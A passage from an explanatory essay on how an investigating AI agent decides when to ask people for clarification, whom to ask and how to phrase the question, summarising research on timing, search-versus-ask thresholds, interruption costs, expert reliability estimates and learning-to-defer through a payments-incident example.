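A late answer is usually worth less than an early one, but an agent that has missed the best moment should not conclude that it is better to keep quiet. Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none, but their own figures contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, clarification 90% of the way through beat no clarification for goals, inputs and constraints. The clearest case of harm is for inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the score was 0.25 with late clarification and 0.33 with none, a difference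 of about two cases in 28.

The steepness of the decline also varies widely between benchmarks. The sharp early window for goals appears on MCP-Atlas, in 18 cases. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks took a single action with complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same point, which flattens the curve. TheAgentCompany reveals little about timing because its tasks were too hard for these models. Success never rose above 0.29, even with complete instructions.

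Late answers also waste work. One measure of this waste is the share of an agent's actions before the answer that don't appear in runs with complete instructions. On TheAgentCompany, this share rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through a run to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because exploring a database can be useful even if an agent with complete instructions would have skipped it.

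All these messages were clarifications, and all were correct. An investigation differs because the agent often can't know at the start what it will need to ask. The payments agent should ask at the start whether its task covers slow payments as well as refused ones, because the answer affects every query it runs. It can't ask about the fraud rule until it has found the 08:50 change. The best time to ask is then, before it spends half an hour on work that assumes the change was harmless.

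### When the models chose their own moment

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which three of the models could ask a simulated user. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, once in each, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

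For questions about the goal, these averages fall well after the early window on MCP-Atlas. But the comparison is indirect, because the timing of a goal clarification made no measurable difference on TheAgentCompany itself. Gulati and colleagues also call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which is odd because every task had something missing. Its low success rate is a better reason to doubt its questions. It succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, although the two models differ in many ways besides how they ask.

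### Searching the records first

Before interrupting anyone, the agent can look for the answer itself. Suppose it wants to know whether someone approved the change to the fraud rule, which may or may not appear in a ticket or a message. In the model by Wang and colleagues, p is the probability that the answer is in the records, and α is the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

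q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, that the first k searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, whether or not the answer is there. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success, the second 0.21 and the third 0.14. The formula treats every search as a fresh chance to find the answer, so it applies only if the agent looks somewhere new or in a new way, since repeating a query adds no information.

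Wang and colleagues first consider an agent that has finished everything else and can only search or wait. Its best policy has two thresholds, both expressed as a number of failed searches. One determines when it asks. The other determines when it stops searching after it has asked, because an agent with a question waiting can go on looking in the meantime. While the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile as long as

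q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the chance that the person is available in a given period. The average wait is therefore 1/a periods. If w and η are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the bracket is 3, and searching is worthwhile while its chance of success is above 0.033. With the probabilities above, the agent stops searching after five failures.

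The threshold for asking also depends on the cost of notifying the person. In the same example, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits if this cost is 1.5 or less, ask after one failed search if it is 3, and ask after three if it is 8. The two thresholds differ because a successful search can avoid this cost only if the agent has not yet asked.

An agent has more reason to ask early when it has other work to do. If it still has logs to read, it can send its question and read them while the person replies, whereas a search would take time away from the logs. An agent with nothing else to do loses time while it waits, so it may as well search first. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the answer has a 0.5 chance of being in the records and one search settles whether it is there. With no other work, searching first is better, at 3.1 units against 3.3 for asking first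 (lower is better). With one period of other work, asking first is better, at 3.55 against 3.60. The margins are small, but the chance that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

That result holds only if the agent can withdraw its question when it finds the answer first. If it can't, asking ends the search, so the agent in the example does better to search before it asks. Across the wider range of settings that Wang and colleagues tried, withdrawal always lowered the total cost, but in 19% to 40% of them people also answered more questions. A low number of questions is therefore a poor measure of good design.

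Withdrawing a question requires some support from the software. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud services and devices, gives each question its own identifier and a time limit, and lets the agent continue with independent work until the reply arrives. A question that expires does not count as approval. It should not count as confirmation of a fact either. If the fraud analyst doesn't reply in ten minutes, the agent should still treat it as unknown whether the rule change was intended.

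### Several agents and one person

When several agents depend on the same person, each answer makes the other agents wait. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on a question's urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere is always optimal if it is calculated for each task separately.

In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the expert should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is even less urgent and which only the expert can answer, the expert should answer B first while A's agent searches the records. That search will probably succeed and leave the expert free for C. Adding C reverses the order of A and B even though neither has changed, so an agent that sees only its own task can't work out when to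 ask, and something has to coordinate the questions centrally.

An exact solution becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues' approximation solves the problem for each pair of tasks and adds up the delays that the tasks in each pair cause each other. They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. Its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking.

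Those simple rules fail in opposite conditions. Always asking came within 6.3% of the optimum when the person was always available, but was 60% worse than the optimum when the person was available a quarter of the time. Searching once before asking did worst when the person was always available, because the agent delayed questions it could have settled at once by asking.

A policy that planned each task carefully but ignored the others was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, so a team running three or four agents may not need anything more complex. The case for coordination is stronger in larger groups. With 48 tasks, the pairwise method improved on planning each task alone by 12%. The method needs estimates of how often the person is available and how likely a search is to succeed, and wrong estimates can worsen its results. When Wang and colleagues set availability too low by 0.2,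 the worst case rose to 10% above the optimum.

The model also assumes that every answer is correct, whether it comes from a person or from the records. Suppose instead that answers can be wrong, and that acting on a wrong one means a loss of 10 units in the earlier example. If the records are wrong 20 percentage points more often than the person, a successful search is worth 2 units less. The bracket in the condition falls from 3 to 1, and the agent should stop after three failed searches instead of five. If the gap is 30 points, searching is worth nothing and the agent should wait for the reply. If the person is wrong 20 points more often than the records, the agent should make a sixth search.

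Wang and colleagues ran a small case study with a recent model, gpt-6.1-sol, in which agents chose suppliers and searched packets of documents for a missing delivery deadline. The agents recognised all 91 packets that contained the right deadline and rejected all 276 that held only drafts, superseded versions and other decoys. These results are encouraging, but the packets were designed to be distinguishable, and a scripted human always gave the true answer. The study doesn't show what happens when a ticket is out of date but isn't marked as such, or when an engineer misremembers.

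### What an interruption costs

In the payments case every question counts as 5 minutes, but in practice the disruption depends on what the person is doing. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short tasks such as adding numbers and answering questions about a passage. A news item or an investment decision interrupted half of them in the middle of a task and the other half between tasks. People interrupted in the middle took 3% to 27% longer over the main tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. The tasks lasted about 30 seconds, so delaying the interruption by a few seconds was enough to avoid much of the harm.

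The finding doesn't apply directly to an engineer diagnosing a fault, who may not reach a break for half an hour. But studies of programmers at work suggest that breaks matter there too. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant offered unrequested suggestions. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions made just after they had committed code, which usually marks the end of a unit of work. They engaged with 31% of those made just after they had rejected an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62%.

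Software is worse at inferring a break from subtler signs. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), another study of programmers, 12% of 398 interventions disrupted the person's work. Interventions at the boundaries between tasks generally worked best, while treating a new comment or a selected piece of code as an invitation to help caused many false alarms. Programmers can ignore such offers of help without consequence, but an agent's question is harder to ignore if the investigation can't continue without the answer.

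An agent can also let the person choose when to take a question. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, had 36 people play a game of catching falling characters while a matching task kept interrupting them. The interruptions appeared immediately, waited until the player accepted them, waited until software detected a quiet moment in the game, or arrived on a fixed schedule. Players were most accurate at the game when they could choose, but they left more of the matching tasks late or undone. With immediate interruptions, they responded fastest but made the most mistakes in the matching task. McFarlane recommends letting people choose unless small delays are critical. By that rule, an agent investigating last month's refused payments should leave its question for the analyst to open when convenient, while an agent investigating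 refusals that are still happening should page the on-call engineer.

The software that decided when to interrupt players treated them as free when few characters were in the air. But characters also fell to the ground while a player was dealing with an interruption, so the software sent more interruptions to a player who was already busy. An agent that takes an engineer's silence in the incident channel as a sign of free time could make the same mistake.

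Waiting for a question that may never come also disrupts people's work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day. The participants couldn't predict how long an agent would run or whether it would need them. They felt they were wasting time when they stayed to watch, but their attention fragmented when they turned to something else. An agent could help by telling the fraud analyst, for example, that it will probably have a question within ten minutes, or that it no longer expects to have one.

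### Limits and batches

A team can reduce the burden on its experts by capping the number of questions an agent asks. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested caps of one, two and three questions on customer-service tasks with eight models and simulated users. They estimated the burden on the user based on the number of questions, how hard each was to read and whether it was worth asking. The caps reduced this burden by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. But the agents could get much of that score without asking anything, and the caps preserved only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking.

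A hard cap is therefore risky in an investigation, where the fourth question may identify the cause. It is better to remove unnecessary questions. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 74% of the judgments that picked a side, the conversation whose questions were less worthwhile seemed more tiring. The length of the questions made little difference. Checking each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said cut the burden by a further 13% under the same cap, with little loss of score. Without that record, the check removed both good and bad questions.

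Newer models ask fewer unhelpful questions. On telephone-support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Given the value they assigned to users' attention, Zhang and colleagues found that the three most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five with a limit of one.

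An agent can interrupt an expert less often, without dropping any questions, by asking them in batches. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with 237 smartphone owners. People who received their notifications three times a day for two weeks felt more attentive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than people who received them as usual. A group that received no notifications got few of these benefits and felt more anxious. Participants could still open an app whenever they liked, so batching delayed only the alerts. An agent can similarly keep its less urgent questions in a list that the expert can open at any time.

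During an incident, an agent that could hold a question and ask it together with a later one has to compare the interruption this saves with the delay it causes. Suppose a question takes 5 minutes of the on-call engineer's time, and 3 of those come from the interruption itself, however many questions the agent asks at once. If the agent will have a second question in 2 minutes and can do nothing useful until then, holding the first saves the engineer 3 minutes and delays the investigation by 2. If the second question is 10 minutes away, the agent should ask the first one now. Holding a question causes no delay if the agent has enough independent work to last until the reply arrives.

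Wang and colleagues model a human who answers at most one question per period, so their model doesn't cover batches of questions. They point out that real people often check in for a while and answer several questions in one session, so an agent should have its questions ready when the session starts. It should leave out any question that an earlier answer could make unnecessary. For example, if the fraud analyst confirms that the 08:50 change was a mistake, the agent has no reason to ask what the change was meant to achieve.

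## Working out what each expert knows

In the payments case, a question is worth 5 minutes only if the person who answers is right more than 70% of the time. The agent has to estimate that figure before it has the answer, and it can't check the answer because it doesn't know the truth itself. The figure also depends on the question. The fraud analyst probably knows whether anyone meant to change the rule at 08:50 but may have no idea whether refusals usually start twenty minutes after a faulty release. For the on-call engineer it may be the other way round. The agent therefore needs a separate estimate for each person on each subject.

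### Who knows what in a group

People who work together deal with this problem by remembering who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues described the idea in 1985, in work on close relationships, and called it transactive memory. Members of a group learn what each person knows and use that to get information from the right person, so nobody has to remember everything. An engineer who has never read the fraud rules can still get an answer about them quickly if they know which analyst maintains the rules.

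Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, describe the three parts of transactive memory that researchers usually measure. Specialisation means that members know different things. Credibility is each member's confidence that what the others contribute is reliable. Coordination is the ability to use that separate knowledge without much prompting or duplicated effort. In the payments case, specialisation is the difference between what the analyst and the engineer know, credibility is the agent's estimate of how often each is right, and coordination is getting the question to the analyst without also interrupting two other people. Akgun and Toker cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies by Bachrach and colleagues, which found a stronger link between transactive memory and team performance in countries where people accept large differences in power.

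Users have found AI systems to be poor members of such groups. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly use generative AI for tasks such as programming and writing. The participants had a good idea of what the AI could do but felt that it retained little knowledge of their own abilities. It picked up some of their background during a chat but lost it in the next one, which one participant compared to a restart. Colleagues who already knew what the participants worked on could begin a conversation at a different level.

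The sample was small and left out people new to AI. The interviews recorded users' impressions and did not test any system's memory. The participants also directed the work themselves, rather than answering an investigating agent's questions as experts. Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI has no persistent record of who knows what. That may be true of the chats their participants described, but a developer can store such a record outside the model. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes a workplace assistant that looks up each user's level of expertise in each product area. The assistant uses these levels to adjust its explanations, but an investigating agent could use the same kind of table to choose whom to ask.

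An agent can also ask a whole team. In an example from the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a company's question-answering bot can't determine whether adoption counts the same as birth for parental leave. It sends the question to the human resources team, with three possible answers and a default in case nobody replies, and stores the answer for the next employee who asks. The bot doesn't need to identify which team member understands the policy. This works well for a policy that rarely changes. During an incident, a message to a whole team may interrupt everyone on it, and if the agent records only the team's answer, it has no record of who was able to give it.

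### Job titles and work records

A job title is the easiest evidence to get. It is good evidence of authority, since the service owner can consent to withdrawing the release without understanding the fault. It is weaker evidence of knowledge, but people rely on it heavily. People interviewed by Meske and colleagues checked what the AI told them but felt little need to check what their own coworkers said, especially senior ones. One accepted a supervisor's statements because the supervisor was "much, much smarter than I am". An agent that ranked people by seniority would repeat this habit.

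Records of who did what are often better because they can cover the exact event the agent is investigating. If the change log names the analyst who edited the fraud rule at 08:50, that analyst knows whether the edit was intentional, whatever their title. In the earlier example of the new computing region, a record of the previous Tuesday's work would have led the agent to the team that knew the current settings.

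A record that someone did something doesn't show that they understand its effects. The analyst who edited the rule may not know how many payments it blocks. The name in the log may also belong to a colleague who applied the change for someone else, or to an automated account. Records also become less reliable over time, as people forget what they did and others rebuild the system. In the payments case, the log is a good way to find someone who can explain the purpose of the edit, but it is a poor way to find someone who knows the cause of the problem.

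### The way people frame their requests

An agent that works with the same people every day can also use their messages to judge what they know, but a single message reveals very little. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) took questions from academic tests and had language models place the person asking on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Methods that didn't ask the person anything were right 16% to 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. One reason is that anyone can copy a question full of jargon from a website.

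Their own system first asked each person an average of 1.2 short questions about what they knew and how they reasoned, and its accuracy rose to between 56% and 87%. The highest figures come from simulated users. With human participants, the range was 56% to 77%. Each participant played an assigned level of expertise with the help of a list of concepts that someone at that level should know, which may have made them easier to place than real novices and experts. Probing also takes time. In the payments case, the agent could use that time to ask about the rule instead of the analyst's knowledge. An agent would do better to gather evidence of what the analyst knows before an incident begins.

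A long working session contains much more evidence than one message. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise from novice to expert. It looked for three signals:

- how precisely the user framed their directions
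- what the user asked Claude to verify
- whether the user tended to correct Claude, or Claude the user.

The ratings apply to the task, not the person. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at it. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert at a Python task if they know exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

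Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. By this standard, 15% of sessions rated novice succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of those rated intermediate or higher. For these figures, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and separated people in software jobs from everyone else. Occupation made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other jobs. This is another reason not to treat a job title as a measure of what someone knows about a particular task.

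The link between expertise and success is a correlation, and both measures come from the same transcripts. When a session goes badly, Claude may correct the user more often, which makes the user look like a novice. Asking Claude to run tests may raise a user's expertise rating, and it also creates the evidence that counts as success. People who know more may also differ in other ways, such as having clearer aims. Anthropic could not observe what happened to the work afterwards, and it acknowledges that some sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to serve as a check on Claude's ratings.

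The signals are also an imperfect guide for an investigating agent, because directing a coding agent well is a different skill from answering its questions correctly. They are still a sensible starting point. If the on-call engineer has often corrected the agent about releases, and later evidence proved the engineer right, the agent has good reason to ask that engineer about the 08:40 release. The agent needs the later evidence because, without it, an agent that wrongly corrects an expert would count its own mistake against them.

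### Asking people how much they know

The obvious alternative is to ask people to rate themselves. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026) tested this with shoppers. Participants rated themselves as novices, intermediates or experts in a product area such as laptops or running shoes, and then judged whether each of 30 factual statements about it was true. They then had up to 15 minutes to identify a hidden product by talking to a shopping assistant. The study produced 515 conversations.

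Self-ratings tracked scores on the factual test only weakly. Many people who called themselves intermediates or experts did badly on it, and self-rated novices found the hidden product more often than self-rated experts (44.4% vs. 36.4%). Kostric and colleagues see this as a sign of overconfidence, but it could also be chance, since an eight-point difference is not unusual between groups of about 170 people. Test scores did not predict success well either. The top fifth of scorers found the product 40.4% of the time and the bottom fifth 35.9%. The weak link between self-ratings and test scores is the more dependable result.

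Fügener and colleagues found a similar weakness in a 2022 study in which people and an AI shared a classification task. Results improved when the AI chose which cases to hand to people, but not when people chose which cases to hand to the AI. The people were willing to delegate and tried to do it sensibly, but they could not judge their own ability and so could not tell which cases to keep. This suggests that software can sometimes judge better than a person when that person's help will be useful, which is encouraging for an agent that has to choose whom to ask.

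Self-reports are probably more reliable for narrow facts than for skill. Someone can answer "Did you edit the fraud rule this morning?" from memory, but answering "Are you good at diagnosing payment failures?" requires them to judge their own ability, which people do badly. Agents should also let people answer that they don't know, because people without that option may guess.

### Learning from past answers

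The most direct evidence is how often a person's earlier answers turned out to be right. Suppose the agent has asked the on-call engineer about the causes of ten failures, and the engineer was right about eight. The agent also needs a prior, which is what it believed before it had any answers. With a uniform prior, it treats every level of accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, and its estimate is

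(right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2) = 9/12 = 0.75.

That is above 0.70, so the engineer is worth a 5-minute question, although the expected saving is only 2.5 minutes. The agent has asked the fraud analyst once, and the analyst was right. The same formula gives the analyst 2/3, or about 0.67, which is too low to justify a question. On raw accuracy, the analyst would have ranked above the engineer, with 100% against 80%. The formula moves the analyst's score a long way towards one half because a single answer is little evidence.

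An agent that follows this rule strictly will never ask the analyst again or find out how good the analyst is. Suppose the analyst is the only person available. Asking now loses 1.67 minutes on average. There is a 2/3 probability that the answer proves right, which would raise the agent's estimate of the analyst's accuracy to 0.75. Asking in the next similar incident would then save 2.5 minutes on average. If the answer proves wrong, the estimate falls to 0.5 and the agent stops asking. The expected saving in the next incident is therefore 2/3 × 2.5 = 1.67 minutes, which equals the loss from asking now. If two or more similar incidents are still to come, asking now saves time overall on average. Learning how good an expert is is therefore most useful for subjects that come up often.

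A uniform prior underrates newcomers. It gives a fraud analyst hired last week an estimate of 0.5 on fraud rules, the same as a stranger's. If the company's analysts have been right about 80% of the time on such questions, the agent could start a new one as if it had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. The newcomer's estimate then starts at 0.80, and one wrong answer lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73, which is still high enough to justify asking them a question. Job titles are better used this way, to set a starting estimate that the person's own record gradually outweighs.

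The agent should also keep a separate record for each subject. The engineer's eight right answers might all have been about releases and the two wrong ones about fraud rules. The estimates would then be 9/10 for releases and 1/4 for fraud rules, and the overall figure of 0.75 would be too low for releases and too high for fraud rules. But each split leaves fewer answers per subject, and an agent that separates releases of the payments service from other releases may have no record left to use.

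Even a long record of an expert's answers can be misleading, because it includes only the answers that someone later checked, to questions that the agent chose to send to that expert. If the agent sends the engineer its easy questions and the analyst its hard ones, the engineer will look better than the analyst without knowing more.

### Learning to defer to several experts

Machine-learning researchers have a more general way to learn who is good at what. They extend learning to defer from one expert to several. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which a model that sorts cases into categories gets one extra option for each expert. The model scores every option and picks the highest-scoring one. During training, it receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong decision of its own. If it hands the case to an expert,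 it receives a penalty for consulting them, plus another if the expert is wrong.

The aim is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost for each case. The model learns from the features of each case, so it can detect that the analyst is strong on fraud rules and weak on releases without anyone defining those subjects first.

The standard method requires the correct answer and every expert's answer for every training case. With ten experts and 1,000 cases, that means 10,000 expert answers. Adding experts also makes the learning problem harder. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that with several experts the model inevitably underfits, meaning it misses patterns in the data, while with one expert this happens only under particular conditions. The model underfits because it has to learn which expert to trust. Their remedy uses the data to pick out a reliable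 expert, which makes the problem close to the easier single-expert one.

A model trained on a fixed group of experts is of little use when a new expert joins. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) addresses this with a system that builds a profile of each expert from a small set of past cases, each with the correct answer and the expert's answer. The system uses the profile to predict whether the expert will get a new case right. It uses these predictions to fill in the expert answers missing from its training data. It can also profile a new expert without retraining.

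They tested the method on image classification with ten simulated experts, five of whom were not included in training. In one test with ten categories of image, each expert was always right about eight categories and always wrong about the other two. The classifier alone was right 76.3% of the time, compared with about 89% for the combined system when training included 100 labelled examples per expert.

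The benefit depended heavily on how good the experts were. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the classifier alone. The profile column gives the range for two versions of the method.

| Categories the expert knows | With a profile of each expert | Treating all experts alike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −3.6 to −0.9 | −11.8 |
| 5 of 10 | +4.4 to +4.9 | −3.8 |
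| 8 of 10 | +12.7 to +12.9 | +9.3 |

Profiles matter most for mediocre experts, whose advice makes results worse without profiles but better with them. With weak experts, the system would have done better without consulting anyone. Ramgolam and colleagues say that the method needs a clean initial set, in which each expert is consistently right or consistently wrong about a given kind of case, but real experts are less consistent than simulated ones. In the tests, each profile drew on 50 past decisions with known answers, and few companies will have that many for one engineer and one type of failure.

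### When experts change or have a queue

An expert's accuracy can change. An engineer who moves to another team gradually becomes less familiar with the payments service, and even a good engineer makes more mistakes at four in the morning. Dang and colleagues designed their method for experts whose accuracy drifts and who are not always available. The method also makes the realistic assumption that the system learns only whether the option it chose was right, not what the other experts would have said. To keep its estimates current, the system sometimes picks an available option at random, for the same reason that the algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues sometimes asks at random.

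Under certain assumptions, the system's average cost provably approaches that of the best fixed strategy in its class. The bound on the average gap shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases.

In one experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four topics with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert knew two topics and guessed on the other two, and the topics they knew changed over time. The system kept sending stories to experts who got them right, and its accuracy rose. But it chose at random half the time for the first 400 stories, and 10% of the time after 10,000. A company with a few hundred serious incidents a year could not accept that many random choices. Its agent would have to learn from routine questions, or from past incidents with records of who said what.

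A good expert may also be busy. In the payments case, suppose an analyst who is right 90% of the time can't look at the question for another 8 minutes, and the agent has nothing else to do. The expected loss from asking the analyst is 5 minutes from errors, 5 for the question and 8 for the wait, or 18 in total. The expected loss from asking an engineer who is free now and right 80% of the time is 10 + 5 = 15 minutes, so the agent should ask the engineer.

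*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses queues in more detail. As questions arrive, a language model drafts an answer to each and gives its level of confidence. The system then either accepts the answer or passes the question to a team of experts, which incurs a fee and delays later questions. The paper proves that the best policy is to pass a question on when the language model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below a threshold, and that this threshold falls as the queue grows.

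In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round. The formula then gives a maximum threshold of about 0.69, so the best policy never sends the experts a question that the model has at least a 69% chance of answering correctly, even if they are idle.

The system has to estimate the model's accuracy from completed reviews, which arrive late and cover only the questions it sent to experts. While it has few reviews, the algorithm by Saketos and colleagues uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy rather than choosing questions for experts at random. The low estimate makes it consult experts more at first, so it doesn't stop consulting them too soon. It still takes the length of the queue into account to avoid overloading them.

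The model treats all experts as interchangeable and always right, so it helps an agent decide when to ask a busy team but not whom to ask. The method by Dang and colleagues chooses between people, but it treats each one as either available or not and leaves out how long they would take to reply. A builder who wants to choose between people and account for their reply times has to add the expected wait to each person's cost, as in the example with the analyst and the engineer.

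### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

An expert may also know something and be unable to explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and researchers call such knowledge tacit. An engineer who has watched hundreds of releases may sense that a twenty-minute delay is wrong for a particular service but be unable to give a rule. If the agent asks for the rule, it may get a poor one and then underrate an engineer who judges actual cases very well.

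In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to recover experts' tacit knowledge from what they do. They used conversations in which a tutor responds to a child's mistake in mathematics. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they handle such mistakes and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, with responses from both novices and experts, to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and had it write its own guide to how the experts think.

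They then gave the guides to people who had never tutored mathematics, in groups of about 90, and compared their responses with experts' responses. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10 on how useful and how caring it was. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the guide from the interviews, they scored 0.43 points below, and with the guide GPT-4o had written from the conversations, they scored about the same as the experts.

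This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. GPT-4o's guide did better than the guide from the interviews because it led to more caring responses, with no clear difference in usefulness. In its guide, GPT-4o told tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, which is easy to do and easy for a scorer to notice. When GPT-4o itself wrote the responses, its own guide led to more useful ones than general tips from two university websites on correcting students, but the overall scores did not clearly differ. A language model did all the scoring. Eight experienced tutors who rated a sample agreed with it fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54).

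The guides' usefulness depended on both the number of examples and the strength of the model. Guides that GPT-4o wrote from one to three conversations gave unstable results, while those from larger sets consistently led to higher scores than the experts' own responses. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, wrote guides that did not help.

An agent could try the same with past incidents by comparing what engineers saw with what they decided and writing down the pattern. The record would have to include releases the engineers examined and judged harmless, because a guide written only from faulty releases can't show how they tell the difference. Unlike a caring reply in tutoring, which is good in itself, a guide to diagnosing failures is useful only if its conclusions are right. The agent should therefore test the guide on incidents it hasn't seen, with known causes, before relying on it in place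 of the engineer.

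## What to show the expert

Suppose the payments agent has decided to ask the fraud analyst whose name is in the log beside the 08:50 change. The analyst hasn't seen the payments data and was in the middle of something else. A poor message might read:

> The 08:40 payments release probably caused this morning's card refusals (high confidence). The 08:50 fraud rule change looks routine. Can you confirm?

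The agent would learn almost nothing from a "yes", because the analyst can't know whether the release is to blame. The wording also encourages agreement and presents six-to-four odds as high confidence.

A better message, which adds some details to the example, might read:

> At 08:50 your account lowered the fraud limit for a new card's first payment from £500 to £50 (fraud rule change log). Did you mean to set it to £50? "I don't know" is a useful answer. The payments service has refused 4% of card payments since 09:00. If there is no answer by 09:15, the agent will first examine the release that went out at 08:40 (release history), which would waste 50 minutes if the limit is to blame. The limit is a possible cause because refusals began ten minutes after it changed, but some of the refused cards have paid here before, so it shouldn't apply to them (payments log). The release is also a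 possible cause because it changed the code that contacts the banks (release notes), but payments went through normally for its first twenty minutes (payments log). The agent has ruled out an expired security certificate, since the current one is valid until March (certificate record). It has not checked the fraud system's own logs, which it has no permission to read. If £50 was a mistake, the agent will examine the limit first. If you meant it, the agent will start with the release but keep the limit as a possible cause. If you don't know, it will treat the question as open.

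### What each part does

The question comes first because the analyst may read nothing else. It asks about a single fact and allows "I don't know" as an answer. The next lines give a deadline and what happens if it passes, to help an analyst in a meeting decide whether to step out.

Each finding has a source, so the analyst can spot mistakes, such as a change attributed to the analyst that a script made under their name. Keeping the findings separate from the possible causes lets the analyst dispute a cause without questioning whether the refusals began at 09:00.

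An expert can often help most with the evidence against each cause. The agent believes the limit shouldn't affect cards that have paid before. The analyst may know that the system treats a card as new whenever the bank replaces it, which would remove the objection. With the poor message, the analyst had no chance to point this out.

The list of ruled-out causes keeps the analyst from suggesting them. The analyst also needs the list of things not checked, because otherwise a check that never ran looks the same as one that found nothing. In this case, the analyst may be able to open the fraud system's logs and answer the question in a minute.

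The analyst can use the last part to judge how much care the answer deserves. Writing it also makes the agent check that the answer could change what the agent does.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed structure helps. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), eight language models wrote second opinions on difficult medical cases, both as free text and in a fixed structure. An automated judge, calibrated against doctors' ratings, gave the structured reports higher average scores for seven of the eight models. However, the choice of model mattered more than the format, and the study did not test whether doctors decide better with structured reports.

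The evidence for including findings and their sources comes from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), in which 208 people recruited online assessed an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict, or of the system's uncertainty about it. Participants rated the documents as the most useful source of information whether or not they had an explanation and whether the AI was right or wrong. Those with an explanation opened the documents less often, but relied on them when the explanation seemed inadequate. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess them to judge how reliable the documents were.

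Evidence has to be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. An agent should copy the relevant log line into the message rather than rely on a link to a dashboard.

### The argument against recommendations

The better message leaves out the agent's view that the release is the more likely cause, at 0.6 to 0.4. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that decision-support software should usually withhold such views.

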